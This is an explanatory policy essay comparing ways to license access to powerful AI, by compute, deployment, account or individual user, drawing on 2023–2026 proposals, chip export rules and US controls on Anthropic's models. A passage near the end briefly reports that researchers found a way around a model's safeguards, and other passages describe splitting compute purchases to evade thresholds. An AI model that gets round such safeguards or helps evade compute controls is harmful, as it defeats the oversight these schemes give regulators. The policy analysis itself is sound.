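# Licensing access to powerful AI by compute, deployment or account, or by individual user

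## What an access licence can attach to

Licensing access to powerful AI means requiring permission before anyone may run a powerful AI system, offer it to others or use it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing in testimony to the US Senate in 2023, and legislators, companies and researchers have put forward many versions, which differ on what the licence should attach to. Suppose someone uses a powerful model to break into a hospital's computers. The law could have required a licence for the owner of the chips that ran the model, the company that offered the model, the customer who opened the account, or the person who gave the instructions.

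*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main American proposals. Some would license companies or the professionals who build AI, while others would license the development or release of particular systems. A Microsoft blueprint covered both large models and the data centres that host them. The same choice arises in fishing, where the South Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Snapper Grouper Amendment 46 Decision Document* (2025) includes an action to decide whether a permit goes to a vessel or an angler.

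### Permission in advance

An access licence is permission to run, offer or use a powerful AI system, which the law otherwise forbids. It can be refused or withdrawn. Guha and colleagues describe licensing in general this way, with examples ranging from nuclear reactors to concealed pistols. Conditions vary widely. A gun licence may require a safety course and a background check, while officials decide applications to export sensitive goods case by case.

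Registration requires less than licensing. Under the definitions in the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a person who registers an occupation gives the state a name, an address and a description of the services on offer, and need not prove any training. Registration can still be compulsory before work starts. It differs from licensing because a licensing body examines the applicant and can refuse. Official names do not always match these definitions. Many American nursing assistants hold a "certificate", which normally means a voluntary credential, but they may not do certain work without it, so the National Governors Association counts it as a licence. The US Environmental Protection Agency likewise "registers" a pesticide only after weighing the costs and benefits of its use.

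Identity verification checks that an account belongs to a particular real person or organisation. For people, the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, set out three steps. The service collects evidence that singles out one individual, confirms that the evidence is genuine, and confirms that it belongs to the applicant. The guidelines do not cover whether that person is suitable for a service or entitled to it, so a convicted fraudster with a valid passport would pass all three steps.

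*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes combining these measures in tiers. It would allow anonymous use of systems meant for learning. Users of systems for research and experiment would have to register and identify themselves, under terms of use that tighten as the systems become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and only for vetted purposes. Of these measures, the vetting most clearly amounts to an access licence.

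Liability, by contrast, applies after the harm, when a court decides who must pay or face punishment. It doesn't require anyone to get permission first. The prospect of a lawsuit may make people careful, but it does not keep a reckless or malicious person away from the model. Licensing and liability can operate together, as they do on the road, where a licensed driver who injures someone can still be held liable.

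Purchased software also comes with a licence, a private agreement in which the program's owner lets a customer use it on stated terms. The customer usually obtains it by paying or by clicking to accept. Open-weight models, whose parameters people can download and run without the developer's servers, often come with a similar licence. Guha and colleagues exclude such contracts from their discussion of licensing. By contrast, a regulator can refuse an access licence to someone the software's owner would gladly serve.

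### The four units and how they nest

The thing to which a licence attaches is the licensed unit. There are four main candidates.

**Compute** is the chips and chip time that developers use to train AI models and providers use to run them. Engineers often measure it in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development, when a company designs and trains it, and deployment, when people use it. Both phases need chips, so a compute licence can cover both training and use.

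**A deployment** is a particular model or service that a company makes available to others under set conditions. If a company offers one model through a public chat application and also, with fewer restrictions, to a few approved laboratories, it has two deployments. The provider is the company that runs a model and gives others access to it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and detailed case for licensing, distinguished a licence to deploy a new model widely from a licence to develop one. Its reasons for adding a development licence were that thieves may steal a model or insiders may leak it before release, and that companies often use new models internally or try them on a small scale first.

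**An account** is a customer record with login details or keys. One person may use it, or a whole department, or a program that runs unattended.

**An individual user** is the human being who directs the system, whichever account that person uses. If the system is a software agent, meaning an AI system that carries out many steps by itself with software tools, the individual user is the human who gave it the task. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law will eventually have to grant and deny licences to AI agents themselves, because owners cannot foresee or watch everything their agents do. Under all four units described here, however, an agent is something that a licence holder uses and cannot hold a licence itself.

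Chips run deployments, deployments serve accounts, and people or agents use accounts, so a licence at one level affects everyone who depends on that level, usually without naming them. If a regulator withdraws a data centre's licence, every service running there stops, along with the customer work that relies on it, unless the provider can move the service elsewhere.

The nesting is loose, however, because no particular chip belongs to a particular account. A provider runs many copies of a model at once, and even a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world, as Arbel and colleagues point out. One person's request can also involve several deployments. In a scenario their article sets in 2030, a householder taps "Yes" when an agent offers to speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another company's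 model, while a group of small open models inspects nearby routers.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home owns the chips, operates the model and directs it, so there is no account for a licence to attach to.

### A million users and ten thousand accounts

The number of accounts can differ greatly from the number of people using them. A hypothetical provider has 10,000 company accounts, each used by 100 employees, for a total of 1,000,000 users. One more person, unknown to the provider, holds 50 accounts under different names.

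The provider thus has 10,050 customer accounts and 1,000,001 users, an average of about 99.5 people per account. That average describes the company accounts fairly well but gives no sign of the other 50.

If one of 100 employees on a company account uses the model to write fraudulent letters, the provider's records identify the company. Suspending the account stops that employee but also cuts off the other 99. The company may well have given each employee a separate login, but the provider then depends on the company to know who uses each one and on the employees not to share them.

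The secret holder presents the opposite mismatch, because one person appears on the customer list as 50 customers. If the provider closes one account for misuse, 49 remain, and the provider may find no sign of them in the closed account. Licensing each account would give this person 50 licences, while licensing each person would give them one, provided the issuer can discover that the 50 names belong to the same applicant.

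Holding several accounts is not suspicious in itself. A consultant might have one for private use and another for representing a business. NIST lets an identity service allow several accounts per person, but requires it to keep a record of all accounts that share a government identifier or the same core personal details. The provider in the invented example has no such record.

Agents make it even harder to link an account to an individual user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use agents, lists several ways an organisation can lose track of which person or body an agent acted for. The agent may use a service account (a login for a program) that several people share or that is not linked to anyone. Or it may serve several people while the organisation keeps no record of who asked for which task. If all 100 employees of a company send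 their requests to one agent that uses a single key, the provider receives one stream of requests and cannot tell from the key alone which employee was behind any of them.

One remedy for this is identity binding. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes it as authenticating an identity and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. A provider that only authenticates identities knows its customer but may still be unable to tell who directed a given action.

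### Three tests for a licensed unit

The choice of unit affects how well a licensing scheme can work, and three tests allow a comparison.

*Sampling.* A regulator or provider should be able to list the licensed units and check some of them at random. With a sound list, called a sampling frame, it can estimate prevalence, the share of units in which misuse is present.

*Enforcement.* An authority should be able to detect breaches of the licence and impose consequences that deter or stop them.

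*Attribution.* After an act or a harm, an investigator should be able to trace it to the party that should answer for it.

The last of these has two parts when agents are involved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), investigators must find out which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) sets a demanding standard for the second part: a reliable path, subject to due process, from the agent's action to one definite legal person or body. A list of probable culprits would not be enough. Tracing an act to someone does not settle whether that person did wrong, but Arbel and colleagues say it must come first, since a court cannot ask whether a human was negligent until it knows which human.

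### The licence, the duty and the inspection

Officials may inspect something other than the licensed unit, and someone other than its owner may have legal duties. In Britain, for example, the keeper of a car has to register it with the state, the driver has to pass a test to get a full licence, and the manufacturer has to submit the design for approval before putting the model on general sale. Checks can also involve other parties. A speed camera photographs a number plate, and the registered keeper must then tell the police who was driving. A car-hire firm, which is neither the state nor the driver, inspects its customers' driving licences.

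An AI scheme can separate the same roles, and the table gives one plausible arrangement for each unit.

| Licensed unit | Who might have to comply | What an official might check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The data-centre operator or the company renting out chips | Chips, and records of who rented them |
| Deployment | The provider | The model, its safeguards and its conditions of use |
| Account | The customer, and the provider that opens the account | Customer files and logs of use |
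| Individual user | The person, and the provider that lets the person in | The person's licence, or the provider's procedure for checking it |

A duty on one party may also exist mainly to identify another. Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing, for example, would make the company renting out chips establish who its customers are and keep records of them. *The AI Driver's Licence* proposes a system in which users must hold a licence, the company offering the AI system must check it, and the government audits the company.

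## Licensing compute

A compute licence would make it unlawful to own, rent out or use more than a set amount of AI computing power without permission. The idea appeals to regulators because chips and data centres are physical and, unlike a trained model, can't be copied by a thief. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or models: large amounts of it can be detected, its owners can keep others from using it, it can be measured, and a few companies dominate its supply. The smuggling cases and chip rules of 2025 and 2026 tested each part of that argument.

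### The four properties of compute

Large-scale AI work is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialised chips clustered in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. Governments have started to ask for information about both. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But officials who find a data centre may still not know who is using it. Nvidia's B300 chips, which are more advanced than any the United States lets the company sell to China, recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom was using, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

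Excludability, the ability to refuse someone a chip or a data-centre login, has fared worst, because buyers have found ways round export bans. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes a case in which US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. The office of Senator Mike Rounds has cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

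Under the export rules, firms based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in other countries, so many had no need to smuggle them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this trade to the rapid rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the world's importers of AI chips. A scheme that controls only the sale of chips therefore leaves much of their use uncontrolled.

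The claim that compute is quantifiable holds up better. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour and already keep the records they need for billing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for each customer's total, which it takes from *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper by Heim and colleagues:

Compute in FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

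Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the customer's work achieves. Under the proposal, cloud companies would report each customer's total compute to the US government or to accredited auditors twice a year, supported by billing and usage records. The total measures only how much compute a customer used, so two customers with the same total may be doing entirely different things.

A handful of firms dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the machines that print the finest circuits. American legislators still rely on this concentration. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) explains that the proposed Match Act would compel US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Concentration also lets a single seller impose conditions across much of the market. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that "neoclouds" (newer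 cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt software that can track the location of Nvidia's processors. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, notes that US officials could use the results in audits. The controls may erode this advantage, however, because they give China a reason to build its own supply. Sastry and colleagues list such "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance.

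### A know-your-customer scheme for chip rental

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for controlling rented compute. The plan is modeled on banking law, which requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. It targets the training of the most advanced models and leaves the compute used to run finished models for later work.

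Under the scheme, the government would set a threshold in total FLOP, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. Egan and Heim expected this to cover only a handful of models and to affect only companies that could bear the cost, since GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train. The cloud company would keep a running total of each customer's FLOP and begin its checks before the customer reached the threshold.

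The cloud company would then establish who the customer was. A corporate customer would have to supply its name, proof of incorporation, registered address and lists of directors and senior managers. It would also have to name its beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over it or control at least 25% of its ownership, and give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The cloud company would compare these details with official registries and ask in general terms what the compute was for.

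The cloud company would record each time it supplied or denied compute above the threshold. It would also watch for changes in use, such as a customer who had ordered chips to run a model but whose pattern of use looked more like training. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. Possible warning signs include unclear sources of funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than the leading models of the day had needed.

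The scheme becomes an access licence only at the last step, which is refusing compute to some customers. Egan and Heim suggest that the government could bar cloud companies from supplying above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, without a licence. Everyone else would still get service after passing the checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter default, under which cloud companies would have to refuse above-threshold compute to all unverified users, and regulators would inspect the companies' customer records, usage logs and system settings.

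Banking offers some evidence of how compute licensing might work in practice. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 brought a sharp rise in reports, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise split a project into parts and buy compute for each from a different company. Egan and Heim therefore want cloud companies to share information about customers, though they warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

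### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Under such a scheme, the cloud company identifies the users of compute, measures their use, reports them and cuts them off, so the government hardly deals with them directly. Heim and colleagues describe the company as an intermediary in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

Cloud companies are well placed to control access to compute. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud company can suspend service at any moment, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip. Cloud companies can also set finer limits than a customs officer can. A few chips may pose no danger, but a buyer can combine them with others in a cluster that the exporting country never learns about. A cloud company can see how much compute a customer is using and cap it at a chosen level.

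Cloud companies know much less about what their customers do. Some sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking instead at the kind of cluster a customer orders, the way its chips connect and the hours they run, since these tend to differ between training a model and running one. This might help an official tell a developer from a chatbot company, but it would not help much in judging whether a chatbot company is honest.

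Two kinds of user can also avoid monitoring by an intermediary. If a customer rents chips and then rents them out to someone else, the cloud company knows the reseller but may know nothing about the final user. A large technology company that trains models on its own chips has no outside supplier to check it. Egan and Heim say such companies could monitor themselves and keep equivalent records, but self-monitoring would lack the independence that makes an intermediary useful.

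### From a training run to a conversation

Compute records can help an investigator detect large training runs. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on chips that have a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% utilisation. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the job takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 30,000 chips would need about 96 days to finish it. Any cloud company would notice an order of that size.

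Suppose one person has a long conversation with a model that has 10^11 active parameters, the ones used to process each token (a word or piece of a word). A common rule of thumb is two operations per active parameter per token. A conversation of 50,000 tokens then takes 2 × 10^11 × 50,000 = 10^16 FLOP, which one chip can perform in 25 seconds. The training run used as much compute as ten billion such conversations.

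A compute licence can help officials find a large training run but not one person's misuse. A user's 25 chip-seconds of computing look the same whether the user wants help with a school essay or with breaking into a hospital's computers. They are also mixed with other people's use in a shared service, where the cloud company's customer is the model's provider and the user is the provider's customer.

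Agents use more compute, but still too little to stand out. An agent that processed 500 million tokens in a day with the same model would need 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of the compute used in the training run. That is about 69 chip-hours, which three chips could supply in a day.

Misuse is also easier than training to divide among suppliers. The chips in a training run normally have to exchange results constantly, so spreading the run over several cloud companies makes it slower and harder to manage. Separate conversations don't need to exchange anything, so someone could send a thousand of them to a thousand different data centres without these problems.

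### US rules on chips and cloud access

The closest thing to a compute licence in force in the United States is a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on American chips.

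Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will serve a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. Data centres that already provide these companies with more than that have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue.

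Twelve million units equal about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a calculation that The Vanguard USA credits to TechCrunch. At the speed assumed in the example above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete the 10^26 FLOP training run, but they could handle about 2.6 million of the 50,000-token conversations every day. The threshold is low enough to cover a medium-sized service that only runs models, as well as training clusters.

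To prevent evasion, BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips between linked buildings. If a foreign data centre will not or cannot give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a breach unless the exporter resolves the doubt first, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Exporters must also keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But a customer that rents a modest number of chips from each of several unconnected operators may still stay below the limit at every one.

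The need for a licence depends on where the customer's owners have their headquarters, not on what the customer has done. A Chinese company that wants to design medicines can trigger the requirement, while a criminal group in a country outside the list does not, however many chips it rents.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover sales of cloud computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It later supported a bill to change the law, apparently because it thought it needed more authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule had already prohibited these rentals to Chinese firms.

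The Remote Access Security Act would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled chips, issue licences for it and punish breaches. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Some of its aims may survive in another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms.

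The Chip Security Act is closer to becoming law. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though Eastland reports that it has passed one every year for half a century.

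The general know-your-customer rule for cloud companies has made the least progress. The Commerce Department proposed it in January 2024. According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024), it would mainly require US cloud companies to identify the beneficial owners of all accounts, run further checks on foreign customers, and report any foreign transaction that could result in training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The department could also forbid or restrict service to particular foreign persons or countries. The rule appears never to have become final. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as not enacted, using a copy from March 2025.

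US law instead requires customer checks as a condition of some chip exports. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows certain chip sales to China only if, among other things, the recipient has rigorous procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Under this rule and the November rule, a data centre abroad may have to investigate its customers because of the chips it bought, while the general duty on American cloud companies is still only a proposal.

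### Chips that need permission to keep running

A licence built into the hardware would give regulators some control over chips after sale. Sastry and colleagues list "hardware-based remote enforcement" among the possible tools of compute governance. In one simple version, regulators would issue each chip a digitally signed one-month permit. The chip would check the signature and stop or slow down when the permit expired. To renew it, the owner might have to report the chip's location, open its records to inspectors or show that it had checked its customers.

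This would turn a one-time export decision into a permission the authority could withdraw at any time. It would also make smuggling less rewarding, since a stolen chip would work only until its permit expired. Other tools on the list would limit how many chips an owner can connect, or require several parties to consent before a risky training run begins. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these, if any, would be desirable.

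Much of the concern is about who would control the signing keys. An authority that can switch off a rogue data centre can also switch off a hospital's computers or those of a political rival, and a hacker who stole its key might be able to do the same. Even a legitimate withdrawal of a licence would be crude, since it would stop everyone whose work ran on the chip.

The Chip Security Act is much more limited. It concerns where chips are and does not require a permit to run them, although the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 also told the Commerce Department to study further safeguards. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use tracking software weakens that objection, but reporting a chip's location is much easier than shutting down a chip whose owner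 is trying to keep it running.

### Cheaper capability, small models and old chips

Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as AI gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the compute needed for training fell at the same rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^23 two years later. A developer could then reproduce it in 96 days with fewer than 200 chips instead of 30,000. The compute needed is probably falling more slowly than that, because Epoch AI's figure measures money and partly reflects cheaper hardware, but it is clearly falling.

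Egan and Heim anticipated the problem and proposed regular reviews of the threshold, which might be lowered as training became more efficient or raised if society became better at coping with the risks. But each reduction brings in more customers with harmless projects, and the checks cost little only while they apply to a few large companies. The threshold is better at identifying whoever first reaches a dangerous capability than at controlling the many who can afford it later. The time in between may still be valuable if governments use it to prepare.

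Developers can also improve results without more training by letting a finished model spend longer on each problem, which a training threshold does not capture. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers whether cloud companies could instead monitor models as they run. They might look for unusual patterns of compute use, or let an automated system inspect particular logs when it found strong signs of, say, work on a pathogen. The paper doubts that misuse will always need enough compute to attract attention, and the agent that occupies three chips for a day illustrates how little a model can need. It also notes the objection that customer checks may conflict with privacy law. Egan and Heim argue that a cloud company already knows how much compute each customer uses and need not read anyone's data, which is persuasive for counting FLOP but not for inspecting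 logs.

Licensing by compute leaves out almost all small specialised models. Egan and Heim acknowledged in 2023 that some models that needed little compute already raised concerns about biochemical weapons. They did not propose lowering the threshold to include these models, because the government would then collect too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry. Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving small-scale compute unregulated. Advocates of compute governance largely agree with their critics on this point, and look to other safeguards for small models.

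A law that requires new chips to carry a permit system does not affect chips already sold without one. The November rule covers some of these, because a data centre that starts renting installed chips to restricted customers may need a new authorisation. The rule's main leverage over a foreign operator is the threat of losing future supplies, which matters less to an operator who smuggled the chips or doesn't plan to buy more. Old chips will eventually wear out, and faster ones will make up most of the world's compute. But the compute needed for a given capability is also falling, so a chip that is too slow for today's best models may be adequate in two years for a model that is just as capable.

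## Licensing deployments

A deployment licence is official approval that a provider must have before others may use a particular model or service. The regulator examines the product instead of the chips behind it, so even a small model can need a licence if it is dangerous. Approval may depend on what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and who will have access. If the regulator withdraws the licence, the provider must close the service.

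On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted partners that defend computer networks. They were separate deployments, so a regulator could reasonably have approved one and refused the other.

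Unlike most licensed products, software keeps changing after approval. A provider may add a tool, adjust a safeguard or give the model more computing time for each question, and any of these changes can make the service more or less dangerous. A licensing authority would have to decide which changes need a new approval. Requiring approval for every change would delay urgent security fixes, but requiring it for too few could let a provider win approval for a cautious version and then loosen its restrictions.

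### Licensing the company instead

Some of these difficulties disappear if the law regulates the developer as a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for this approach and compare it with American regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. They do not specifically call for a company licence, and they take no position on whether the requirements should be light or strict.

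Their argument is that the models a law should cover are hard to define. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. At about the same time, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that got better results by spending longer on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

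Even the amount of training compute can be disputed. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and officials would have to decide whether that compute counts. They would have to decide the same for training runs that fail and restart, and for models that keep learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and developers would have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold.

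One proposal is to use a company's annual spending on AI research or compute to decide whether the law applies. This would cover perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. Regulators could then also look at dangers that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as an employee who sabotages the company's internal safety systems.

Several recent proposals cover developers based partly on their revenue or spending. Anthropic's policy framework would apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The strictest tier of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, covers companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. These companies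 would have to hire outside assessors licensed by the Commerce Department, as the opinion newsletter Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains, but the bill would not require the companies themselves to be licensed.

Australia also plans to regulate at the company level. Its government announced on 10 November 2026 that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and maintain security controls. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet set the thresholds that will determine which companies these duties cover.

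A spending threshold does not cover a small company with a dangerous model, and this problem grows as AI gets cheaper. Withdrawing a true company licence would also be a clumsy penalty, because it would shut down the company's harmless products along with the dangerous one. Company-level regulation therefore needs some power over individual deployments, which Anthropic's draft bill includes.

### The proposals of 2023

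The early licensing proposals combined the two approaches. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which distinguished a licence to deploy from a licence to develop, proposed that developers assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders check the assessment and keep monitoring the model afterwards. It discussed several ways to make them comply, of which licensing was the strongest.

In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. These companies would have to register information about their models and test them before deployment. The senators' later Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is closer to a deployment licence, since developers would have to give the Energy Department detailed information about their frontier models before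 deploying them. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile account, objects that the department could then nationalise a technology it thought too dangerous. Congress has enacted neither plan.

### The American controls of June 2026

US law did not provide for deployment licences when the government began to control individual models in the summer of 2026. Within a month, the government had allowed or refused access based on the model, the user's nationality and the customer's identity.

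President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It sets up a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

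The order applies to models but does not create a licence. Developers take part voluntarily, and under one of its clauses, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for the release of new models. Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines in the United States, but the clause ruled out such a system.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used export-control law to stop a deployment. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first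 known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The directive named two deployments but restricted access to them by nationality, which is a fact about the individual user. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, said only that this was necessary to ensure compliance. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, explained that the order took effect immediately and that Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A restriction on some users therefore cut off every user of a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

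More time might not have fully solved the problem. National Law Review points out that many people reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or software agents that pass requests to it. To exclude foreign nationals, each of those companies would have had to control which employees and contractors could use the tools.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ on how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the method gave access to Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed some software flaws and produced one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.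 Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. But *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also found no risk beyond those that other public models already pose.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first, on 26 June, to a set of American organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Fable 5 remained offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. The government was now choosing among customers, so the unit being licensed was in effect the account. Checking a short list of organisations was easier than checking the nationalities of the general public.

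OpenAI announced a similar restriction the same day. At the administration's request, it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to the roughly 20 customers the administration had approved. Approval again applied to the customer, but O'Brien mentions no formal order this time. The company called the arrangement temporary, expected to widen access within weeks and said such a process should not become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected that political appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight."

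The restrictions on Anthropic's models ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began. In a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it no longer needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic continued to negotiate wider access to Mythos 5.

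Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. Anthropic reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A deployment licence would often lead to a similar trade-off, giving the regulator a stronger safeguard but making the system less convenient for legitimate users.

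### American rules since July

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to get general approval before releasing a new model. The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During a review of up to 30 days, developers are to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log who uses it.

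The definition was still vague a month later. *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cites a source who said the government in effect relies on companies to know when they are making a new frontier model. An established developer can call an official and ask, but a newcomer may not know whom to call and cannot read the rules.

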